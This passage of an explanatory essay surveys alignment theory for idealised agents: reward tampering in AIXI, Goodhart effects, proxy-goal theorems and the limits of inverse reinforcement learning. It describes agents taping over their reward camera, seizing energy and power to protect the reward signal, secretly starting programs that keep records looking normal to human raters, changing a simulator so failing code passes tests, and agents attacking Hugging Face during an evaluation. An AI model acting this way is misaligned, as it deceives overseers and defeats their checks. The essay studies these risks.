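Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%, and it loses a full step's reward by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can afterwards keep a 1 in front of the camera and gain an extra 0.4 on each of the remaining 999 steps. The test therefore has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4, against a loss of 0.6. The agent runs the test, and its reward matches the paper. That result had zero probability under the box hypothesis,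 so the hypothesis now has a posterior of zero, and the agent cares only about what the camera sees from then on.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent won't stop after taping a 1 to the lens of the camera that reads its reward. Something could still damage the camera, such as an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person trying to fix it. The agent can always use more energy to make this a little less likely, which puts it in competition with people for all the energy on Earth. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) also review arguments that agents such as AIXI would seek unlimited power to control their own reward.

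Cohen restates the six assumptions behind the 2022 argument in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no large initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal, such as the camera's reading.
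4. It can test that hypothesis against the intended one at little cost.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that some achievement is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

An ideal agent with a broad enough prior forms good hypotheses and learns rationally by definition. Its initial bias depends on the prior. If the universal prior gave the camera hypothesis only a thousandth of its rival's weight, the test above would be worthwhile only if the agent had more than about 1,500 steps left. Whether the test is worthwhile also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. With ten steps left and a probability of 1%, the expected benefit is less than 0.04, so the agent leaves the camera alone.

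Cohen accepts that designers could break some of these assumptions. A short-sighted agent might decide that the experiment is not worth running. An agent that has seen only chessboards might strongly favour the simple hypothesis that the world is a chessboard. Designers could also seal an agent in a room with its operator until each task ends, which might make it possible to prove that the agent can't reach its reward. Cohen doubts that many developers would accept such limits, because they want agents that make long-term plans in the real world.

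Critics mostly reject the claim, which Cohen reads into the first assumption, that the agent will try to maximise reward. Commenters on Cohen's essay agree that an advanced agent could work out where its reward comes from, but one points out that it might not want the reward. A monk, for example, may understand that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, and refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Cohen regrets not making clear that he was also claiming the agent would try to maximise reward, but he defends that claim. In his example, developers repeatedly put an agent in unfamiliar video games and let it play each one fifty times. To do well, the agent has to use its score to learn what counts as success and then pursue it. Cohen says this amounts to deliberately maximising reward, whatever the agent's deeper motive.

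The reply explains why such an agent would pursue points within a game, but it doesn't establish that the agent would rather seize the scoring system than play. The monk also seeks rewarding experiences without taking the narcotic. The same commenter adds that an agent with some other goal might still seize its reward button to stop further training from changing that goal. The realistic agent in the previous section has the same motive, which doesn't require any desire for reward.

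The monk objection does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is defined to maximize total reward. This does not establish whether real trained systems also aim for reward.

### Changing what the agent maximises

Everitt and colleagues study designs that remove the incentive to tamper. Their main example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Other squares let the agent itself change the reward for rocks and diamonds. An agent that maximises its future rewards uses these squares to make both kinds of object rewarding, then collects them all.

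One change is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, just as the realistic and ignorant agents of the previous section use their current utility functions. The changed agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with that function, which Everitt and Hutter call evaluating simulated futures. The ordinary agent instead predicts the rewards it will receive, which they call simulating future evaluations.

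In the grid, a realistic agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An ignorant agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

Like the earlier theorem about realistic agents, these results assume that the environment doesn't respond directly to changes in the agent's code.

This change stops the agent from gaining by rewriting its reward function, but the agent can still gain by faking the function's input. If the current function scores whatever the camera shows, the agent can still raise its score by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera. Cohen argues that such an agent would build other agents to supply it with the highest-scoring observations.

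To remove that incentive, designers can define utility over states of the world instead of observations. Suppose the button agent has pressed the button but hasn't seen the result, and it believes there is a 2/3 chance of success. It then tapes a picture of a success over its camera. It will see that picture whether or not the press succeeded, so the picture has a likelihood of 1 in both cases:

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1}=\frac{2}{3}$$

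The agent's belief and expected utility don't change, because it updates exactly and remembers that it faked the evidence. A bounded agent that forgot about the tape might be fooled.

Bill Hibbard proposed building this by giving the reward function the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations, an approach that Everitt and colleagues examine. The function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might store a 90% belief in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the first format would misread the updated model's belief as 90% confidence in the second possibility, and so reward the wrong thing. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, or its beliefs won't contain that information.

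Cohen thinks designers would have to supply a perfect model of the world by hand, which would make the approach unworkable outside simple settings. Everitt and colleagues require less, since their agent can learn its model as long as the reward function can interpret it. But we can't yet assume that a program could reliably find "the task is done" inside a learned model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* agrees that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler and more serious failures, such as an agent shooting itself because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

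A third design, *decoupled feedback*, changes how the agent learns what is valuable. An agent usually learns the value of a situation by being in it and receiving a reward. If paper covers the camera in that situation, the agent's only report comes from the covered camera. With decoupled feedback, people also rate situations that the agent isn't in. They could tell the agent beforehand that a world with a covered camera is worth nothing to them, so it wouldn't have to judge that world from the covered camera's report alone.

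For this to work, the ratings must reach the agent intact and people must be able to judge what they rate. Cohen doubts that people can. He imagines a person rating a long record of complicated actions followed by normal-looking observations. Through some of those actions, the agent has secretly started other programs that gather power for it and keep its observations looking normal. The person sees nothing wrong and rates the record highly. The agent then learns to value whatever looks good to someone who sees only the record, which gives it a reason to produce records that look good.

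Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that a reward maximiser works against one safeguard after another, yet the problem vanishes once the agent judges predicted futures with its own utility function. Reward tampering is therefore rational for AIXI and any other ideal agent that maximises the reward it will receive, but it need not be rational for an ideal agent that judges what happens in the world by its present values. Designers still have to specify those values, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that a utility function that recognises objects only fairly well could lead back to wireheading.

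### Reward as a signal

Another reply is that AIXI may be the wrong model. In practice, developers use reward to teach a system some behaviour and do not value the number itself. A commenter on the 2026 announcement of AIXI Labs, an organisation that studies AI safety using AIXI, argues that AIXI solves a problem in which reward does not have to teach anything. On this view, it is unsurprising that AIXI ignores what the designers meant by the reward, and a learner built to understand them need not resemble AIXI. People learn what others want even though they know that everything they learn about others comes through their eyes and ears.

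Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a Bayesian agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. They also constrain its actions to remove the incentive to wirehead. The constraint refers only to the agent's beliefs, so designers don't need to list every action that counts as wireheading.

Whether this approach works depends on the likelihood, the part of the agent's beliefs that connects rewards to what people want. If the agent believes that the camera reports people's values only while nothing covers it, then a paper with a 1 on it is no evidence about those values, and the agent gains nothing by taping it up. But suppose the designers gave the agent the simpler belief that the reading always equals the true value. The paper would convince the agent that the world is perfect, and the agent would have as much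 reason as AIXI to put it there. Everitt and colleagues point out that in a related design, where the agent learns the intended reward function directly, it can't learn the likelihood from its own data because it never observes the true reward, so the designers have to supply the likelihood.

The signal reply therefore refutes the claim that every ideal learner would tamper, but designers still have to write a difficult specification. It also doesn't settle what today's training methods produce. The commenter notes that developers mostly reward models on short tasks through fairly secure channels, after pretraining that may make their behaviour easier to predict. AIXI Labs expects agents that keep learning over long periods to become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, though it says this claim needs a more rigorous argument. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues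 that as long as developers reward only behaviour, seizing the reward remains a valid solution, no matter how long they prevent it. While the channel is secure, a system that wants reward can behave identically to one that has learned the intended lesson, just as the box and the camera always showed the same number before the paper test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scoring, not to steal the answers. This resembles the paper test, in which an agent gives something up to find out what its reward depends on. But it doesn't establish that the agents valued reward for its own sake, since an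 agent determined to pass for any other reason would also want to know how it was scored.

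## Does perfect reasoning make an imperfect goal safe to optimise?

An agent that leaves its reward signal alone can still do harm if the goal behind the signal is wrong. People often judge what they care about by something easier to measure, such as education by test scores. A *proxy goal* is a stated goal that only imperfectly matches what people want. The usual problem with proxies is described by *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that tries to publish as many papers as possible. Its research may improve at first, but eventually the department sends out many versions of the same paper.

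A measure used as a goal can fail in two ways. It may be a noisy estimate of the right quantity, so that the highest score is partly due to luck. It may also leave out part of what people want, even if it is recorded accurately. An ideal Bayesian agent can correct for luck, but good reasoning doesn't add what is missing from its goal.

### The best estimate is usually too high

Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and studied its size in *The Optimizer's Curse*. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With thirty, the average is about 2, according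 to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse weakens when some options really are better, but only slowly. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that the average disappointment is still 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation.

Suppose the true values of 100 options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent error from the same distribution. The estimates then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Half the variance in the estimates is error, so the true value of that option averages only half that, about 1.77.

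A Bayesian agent expects this. If *x* is an estimate and *v* the true value, the agent's posterior average for *v* is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}} \times x = \frac{x}{2}$$

Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. The agent sees an estimate of 3.55, predicts 1.77 and gets 1.77 on average, so the disappointment disappears. Smith and Winkler recommend this method and call it "disciplined skepticism".

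Shrinkage halves every estimate in this example, so it doesn't change the choice, but it can when some estimates are more reliable than others. An estimate of 4 whose error has a variance of 3 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 3 whose error has a variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, so the agent picks the second option even though its original estimate was lower.

These results depend on the agent's prior. An agent that wrongly thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 2 shrinks each estimate by only a fifth, so it predicts about 2.84 and still gets 1.77. Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, points out that exact updating removes only the disappointment that the agent's own prior can predict. If the prior gives some weight to the correct spread, the agent can learn it from experience, but experience helps less with extreme options, which the agent has rarely seen. The *AISC team report*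 adds that the best-looking actions usually lie far from the cases where designers have good data, so the agent has to rely heavily on its prior about how trustworthy the proxy is.

### When the goal leaves something out

Suppose the department gives an ideal agent the job of improving its research, and the agent is certain that only the number of papers matters. By Bayes' theorem, a hypothesis with a prior of 1 has a posterior of 1 after any evidence the agent considers possible, and a hypothesis with a prior of 0 stays at 0. So if referees complain about the papers, the agent learns how referees behave, which may help it publish more, but it doesn't learn that quality matters. If the designers instead wrote the goal directly into the utility function, as in the mistyped button example, the agent has no belief about the goal for evidence to change.

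*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that optimises an imperfect proxy for what people want. The world has several attributes, and people want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The proxy rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one. The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

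"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy objective ignores ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise, the agent could reduce an ignored attribute further, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and raise its score.

The paper's example is an online recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system raises these, the total can rise to 20, with all four attributes at 5. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues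 until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition for the loss to have no limit. Setting aside the lower limits on the attributes, the set of states that the resources allow and that reach at least a given level of true utility must be *compact* for every such level. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resources or takes true utility below that level. If the condition holds, optimising any such proxy eventually takes true utility down to any given level or below, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough for that level.

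Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm in the actual world, where attributes may not be able to fall very far. In his example, true utility is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. An agent that starts with 2 units of each ends with about 4.25 of happiness and none of beauty, so true utility rises slightly from 4 to about 4.25. An agent that starts with 3 units of each ends with the same amounts, so true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

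Neth proposes a simpler condition. Some attribute that the proxy ignores must be above its minimum today, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today's. Under this condition, an agent that fully optimises the proxy leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. This seems a better account of the danger, and it doesn't require unlimited losses.

Neither version depends on a reasoning mistake. The model contains no uncertainty, and the theorems hold for any optimisation method that eventually maximises the proxy.

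Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the agent can serve people better if it holds the ignored attributes constant, or if people keep replacing the proxy as the world changes. Neth objects that these remedies require people to measure or control the attributes they left out because those attributes were hard to measure. Replacing the proxy also requires the agent to allow it.

### How accurate would a fixed goal have to be?

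A goal can also fail because it contains a small error rather than because it leaves something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that slightly reward something useful only as a means. Suppose reaching the real goal earns a reward of 100 but takes 40 steps each time, an average of 2.5 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for every step spent at a useful halfway point, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there for ever and never reach the real goal. This happens even though the proxy overvalues each step there by only a twentieth of the main reward.

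In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a training process could rule out such errors by guaranteeing that an agent's values closely match people's. They call a goal catastrophic if ever stronger optimisation of it drives the value to people down to its lowest possible level. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a given fraction of those states. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic goal can satisfy any guarantee that allows the values to differ in even one state.

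Their illustration is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An ideal agent with these values chooses the crash, but a weaker optimiser might not. One model of a weaker optimiser multiplies each setting's starting probability by *e* to the power of *k* times its value to the agent, where *k* measures optimising power, and rescales the probabilities. If all four settings start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at *k* = 0, about 70% at *k* = 10 and over 99.9% at *k* = 100. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, so even a guarantee that the values differ in at most one setting per million would not rule out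 this kind of error.

Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, a catastrophic goal can pass the test however strict it is, because the goal can match people's values almost everywhere and have a very thin spike in value at the worst state. A goal can also fail even if it includes everything people care about. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but trade them off at the wrong rate and serve as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction.

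These results apply only to highly capable agents, since they describe what happens as optimising power grows without limit. They also show only that catastrophic goals could pass the tests. Cross and colleagues say a thin spike isn't a natural goal for training to produce, and their model doesn't estimate how likely one is.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a safe goal must contain. In its model, designers write a goal that scores only outcomes, and the agent then learns how its environment works and maximises that goal. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and tries to minimise outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

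Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. A robot with an untrained controller simply falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in ways that are terrible for people. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold *V* between these baselines, and prove that a goal that avoids this must contain at least

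$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

bits of information about what people want. Here ε is the average true value of the result when a capable agent pursues the best goal one could choose without any such information, plus half a standard deviation. The number *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome gives the highest chance. A low *p* raises the requirement because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the goal has to identify safe ones for many different situations.

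With *V* = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by supposing that identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem alone doesn't show that a safe goal is out of reach, because that depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured for a realistic task.

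The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes but not between them. Real values probably have more structure than that, which could reduce the amount of information needed.

This result also requires a highly capable agent that already knows its environment. An ideal reasoner that has just been switched on might not know enough to cause a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, a very small amount of information is enough to write a goal that lets a suitably limited agent do better than an uninformed one.

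### What nobody evaluates

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that the AI is highly capable. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure. In their version, an AI divides limited effort among several aspects of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what its designers want.

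Suppose two aspects of an AI's work matter equally to its designers, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of 100 units of effort gives a total quality of about 14.1. Now suppose the evaluation covers only one aspect and gives it the correct weight. If the evaluation and the designers' wishes each account for half of the AI's motivation, the AI gives the unevaluated aspect half the weight of the other. It then spends 80 units on the evaluated aspect and 20 on the other, for a total quality of about 13.4. Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind is inevitable under their assumptions.

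They argue that the loss grows as AI systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, there are at least 55 aspects to evaluate with ten tools and at least 5,050 with a hundred. An evaluation that covers five aspects per tool would cover at most 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred.

The result requires scarce resources, but not a highly capable agent or a bounded reasoner. Wang and Huang treat computation as the scarce resource. An ideal agent has unlimited computation, but it would still have to divide up time, money or materials. The result also assumes that the evaluation has some influence on what the AI pursues. An AI that had fully adopted its designers' goal would split its effort evenly, whatever the evaluation covered. Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some level of capability an AI would start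 to weaken the evaluation itself.

### When uncertainty about the goal helps

These failures are worst when the agent is certain of its goal. Suppose the recommendation system thinks there is a 50% chance that diversity and well-being matter as much as revenue and engagement, and a 50% chance that they don't matter at all, so it gives them half weight. Its best choice is then about 6.3 units each of revenue and engagement and 3.2 each of diversity and well-being, for a true total of 19.0 instead of 14.1. A 10% chance that they matter as much would raise the total to 15.5.

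Uncertainty helps here because the agent can protect the doubtful attributes while giving up little on the others. Demski argues that uncertainty doesn't always help. Suppose the agent gives the true goal a weight of 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.7 over several wrong goals, each scored from 0 to 1. A compromise plan scores 0.6 on every goal. Another plan scores 1 on all the wrong goals and 0 on the true one, so the agent chooses it for its higher expected score of 0.7. Demski says that, without further assumptions, the true goal is guaranteed some consideration only if it has more than half the weight.

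Armstrong replied that this overlooks how people's values work. If losing something essential is a disaster and not just a lower score, the true goal might give the second plan −10 instead of 0. The plan's expected score would then be 0.7 − 3, or −2.3, and the agent would choose the compromise. This seems right, but the agent has to know that the loss would be a disaster and have the true goal among its hypotheses.

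The agent also has to know how wrong its proxy can be. Errors have *heavy tails* if very large ones are much more common than a bell curve allows. As a simple stand-in for heavy tails, suppose that one in a hundred of the estimates in the earlier example comes from a faulty instrument, whose errors are a hundred times larger. An agent that knows this still shrinks an estimate of 3.55 to about 1.77. But it shrinks an estimate of 10 to about 0.001, because a sound instrument would almost never produce one that high, so it prefers the option estimated at 3.55. An agent that trusts every instrument shrinks the 10 to 5 and chooses an option that is probably ordinary.

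*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines agents that maximise the proxy itself and so can't make this correction. The proxy is the true utility plus an error, and the agent is penalised for departing from its earlier behaviour. Developers often use such a penalty when they train language models. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies score extremely high on the proxy but gain almost no true utility.

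Suppose that under the earlier behaviour an error larger than *x* has probability 1/*x*², so errors above a million have a probability of one in a trillion. A new policy could produce such errors once in every thousand actions and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average proxy score by roughly 1,000 or more, but the standard penalty is only about 0.02 because the other 999 actions are unchanged. True utility hardly changes. If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of true utility, the best policy under the penalty raises true utility, and can raise it without limit.

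Designers who can't make the goal or the agent's uncertainty accurate enough could limit how hard the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilisers*, which choose at random from a top fraction of the actions. In the railway network with twenty switches and one wrongly valued setting, a quantiliser that picks from the top tenth of settings chooses the wrong one about once in 100,000 tries, whereas an ideal agent chooses it every time.

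## Can an ideal agent learn what people value?

An agent that is unsure of its goal can try to infer what people want from evidence such as their choices. This is called *value learning*. The best-studied method is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), in which an algorithm observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Here a reward function records how much the person values each outcome.

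### The easy goal inference problem

A real agent has limited evidence about people and limited time to think about it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano removes both limits in what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, in which an AI has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI must produce a reasonable account, even an approximate one, of what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

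The table would be enough if the person were perfectly rational and the AI knew it. Suppose a woman has the same payoffs as the first button agent, 3 for a success and −5 for a failure, and knows the button's success rate. She presses whenever the rate is above 5/8, where her expected payoff is positive. An AI that sees her press at a rate of 0.8 can conclude that a failure is less than four times as bad for her as a success is good. If she declines at 0.6, a failure must be more than 1.5 times as bad. Further choices narrow the ratio to 5/3. The AI can't tell payoffs of 3 and −5 from payoffs of 6 and −10, but both lead to the same choices.

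Economists also estimate preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods alongside IRL. The largest real application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano expects this approach to work in narrow domains such as driving, where people choose fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly correct. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company.

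In those wider domains, people make systematic mistakes. An AI that copied the table would act exactly as the person does and repeat her mistakes. To do better, it has to know which of her choices to correct, and the table doesn't include that information. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". Researchers normally prefer whichever model predicts best, but that test doesn't help here because the table already predicts her choices perfectly.

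### One choice, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes this difficulty precise. It treats a person's behaviour π as the result of a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into choices and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. The AI is given π and has to infer *R*.

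Every reward function is provably compatible with every possible behaviour π, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

The woman at the button presses when the success rate is 0.8. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Her value for success / failure | How she chooses | What would serve her at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, reward *R* | 3 / −5 | Takes the action with the highest expected value | Pressing |
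| Anti-rational planner, reward −*R* | −3 / 5 | Takes the action with the lowest expected value | Not pressing |
| Fixed habit, no reward | 0 / 0 | Presses whenever the rate is above 5/8 | Nothing matters to her |

Watching her at other success rates doesn't help. At a rate of *q*, pressing has an expected value of 8*q* − 5 under the first explanation and 5 − 8*q* under the second, so it is the best action under the first exactly when it is the worst under the second. All three explanations give probability 1 to everything she does, so their relative weights don't change under Bayes' theorem. If the AI began with equal weights, the expected benefit to her of pressing at a success rate of 0.8 is (1.4 − 1.4 + 0) / 3 = 0, and even with the complete table, the AI has no reason to press or not to press.

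Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the AI does, its shortfall from the best result under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

An ideal agent can have a prior that penalises contrived hypotheses, such as AIXI's universal prior, which favours short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity in the same way and argue that favouring simplicity does not select the intended pair, even though the anti-rational explanation looks contrived.

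A program that contains a compatible pair can compute the person's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The habit explanation comes very close to this minimum because it consists of the behaviour and an instruction to ignore rewards. So does a fourth explanation, in which the woman is perfectly rational and her only desire at each moment is to do exactly what she does. The anti-rational explanation needs only two more minus signs than the rational one, so favouring simpler explanations separates those two by a small factor at most.

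The intended pair must contain more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of their preferences must specify how much of each price was a mistake, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If recording such judgements takes 100 bits beyond the behaviour itself, and the habit explanation takes 10, then the universal prior gives the habit explanation 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times as much weight. Both explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, so observing the behaviour will not change that ratio.

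Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the unwanted pairs are among the simplest in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They concede that someone could design a language in which the intended pair is shortest. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the intended pair is more complex than the unwanted ones, and they support this with examples and with the long history of failed attempts to define human rationality.

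The habit explanation also does little harm by itself. It makes every action equally good, so an agent that maximises expected value chooses based on its other hypotheses. The fourth explanation matters more, because an AI that took it seriously would try to do whatever the woman would have done, even when she would have been mistaken.

### What assumptions about people can add

People infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. An ideal agent would also need some of these assumptions to infer what people value.

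A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they usually take the better option, and do so more reliably when it is much better. In a simple version, the odds that the woman presses are *e*<sup>*v*</sup> to 1, where *v* is her expected payoff. At a success rate of 0.8, the odds are about 4 to 1 if her reward function is *R* and 1 to 4 if it is −*R*. Each press therefore multiplies the odds in favour of *R* by about 4, and five presses multiply them by more than 1,000. Without the assumption, the presses would not change the odds.

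The noise also reveals how strong her preferences are, since she will make serious errors less often than minor ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that if an AI assumes only that a person's average loss from poor choices fades as she learns, it can identify her preferred action in each situation but nothing general about her other preferences. If the AI instead assumes noisy rationality, the paper can bound the error in the whole inferred reward function. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planners who think ahead a little, act and then plan again, which lets an algorithm infer a goal even from a plan that fails.

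A wrong assumption can make more data harmful. Suppose the woman overestimates every success rate by 0.1, so she presses whenever the true rate is above 0.525. An AI that assumes she knows the true rates will infer that a failure costs her only about 3.3 for every 3 she gains from a success. At a rate of 0.6, it presses on her behalf and expects her to gain about 0.47, but she loses 0.2 on average. Watching her longer only makes the AI more certain of the wrong payoffs.

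Researchers disagree about how fragile this makes value learning. Skalse and Abate point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that all the standard models of human behaviour are wrong to some extent, and find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they chose those biases to do as much damage as possible. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Better models of human behaviour would then steadily improve value learning if those assumptions hold for people, but otherwise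 a nearly correct model might be little better than a poor one.

An AI can also do more than watch. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who chooses repeatedly between slot machines while the AI sees her choices but not the results. If she mistakes a fifth of her failures for successes, a machine that pays out half the time seems to pay out 60% of the time. She then behaves exactly as an unbiased person would if the machine really paid out 60% of the time, so the AI can't tell the two people apart, however long it watches.

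The AI could instead make the machine fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, but someone with a strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what she already believes, keeps playing. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can identify a bias that depends on the person's beliefs, if she starts out confident enough in the machine. It can't identify someone who overlooks some of her successes, because a run of failures looks the same to her as to anyone else. The test also requires the AI to make things go wrong for the person on purpose.

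If the AI asks a person what she wants, it still has to assume that people mostly tell the truth about what they want. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that when two possible worlds would produce the same record but call for different actions, any method that uses only the record must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. It lists reliable statements of preference among the remedies. But Christiano's table already includes everything the person would say if asked, and an anti-rational planner could give misleading answers as consistently as it makes bad choices.

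Examining the person's reasoning would provide new evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and bets against Bob. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he will win. Both motives lead to the same bet. An investigator who could read Alice's reasoning might tell them apart, but only by knowing which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour.

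### Learning with the person's help

In standard IRL, the person acts as if no one were learning from her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced CIRL, a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the number θ that determines it. The robot always aims to maximise her reward, so if it learns that she wants coffee, it makes her coffee but doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

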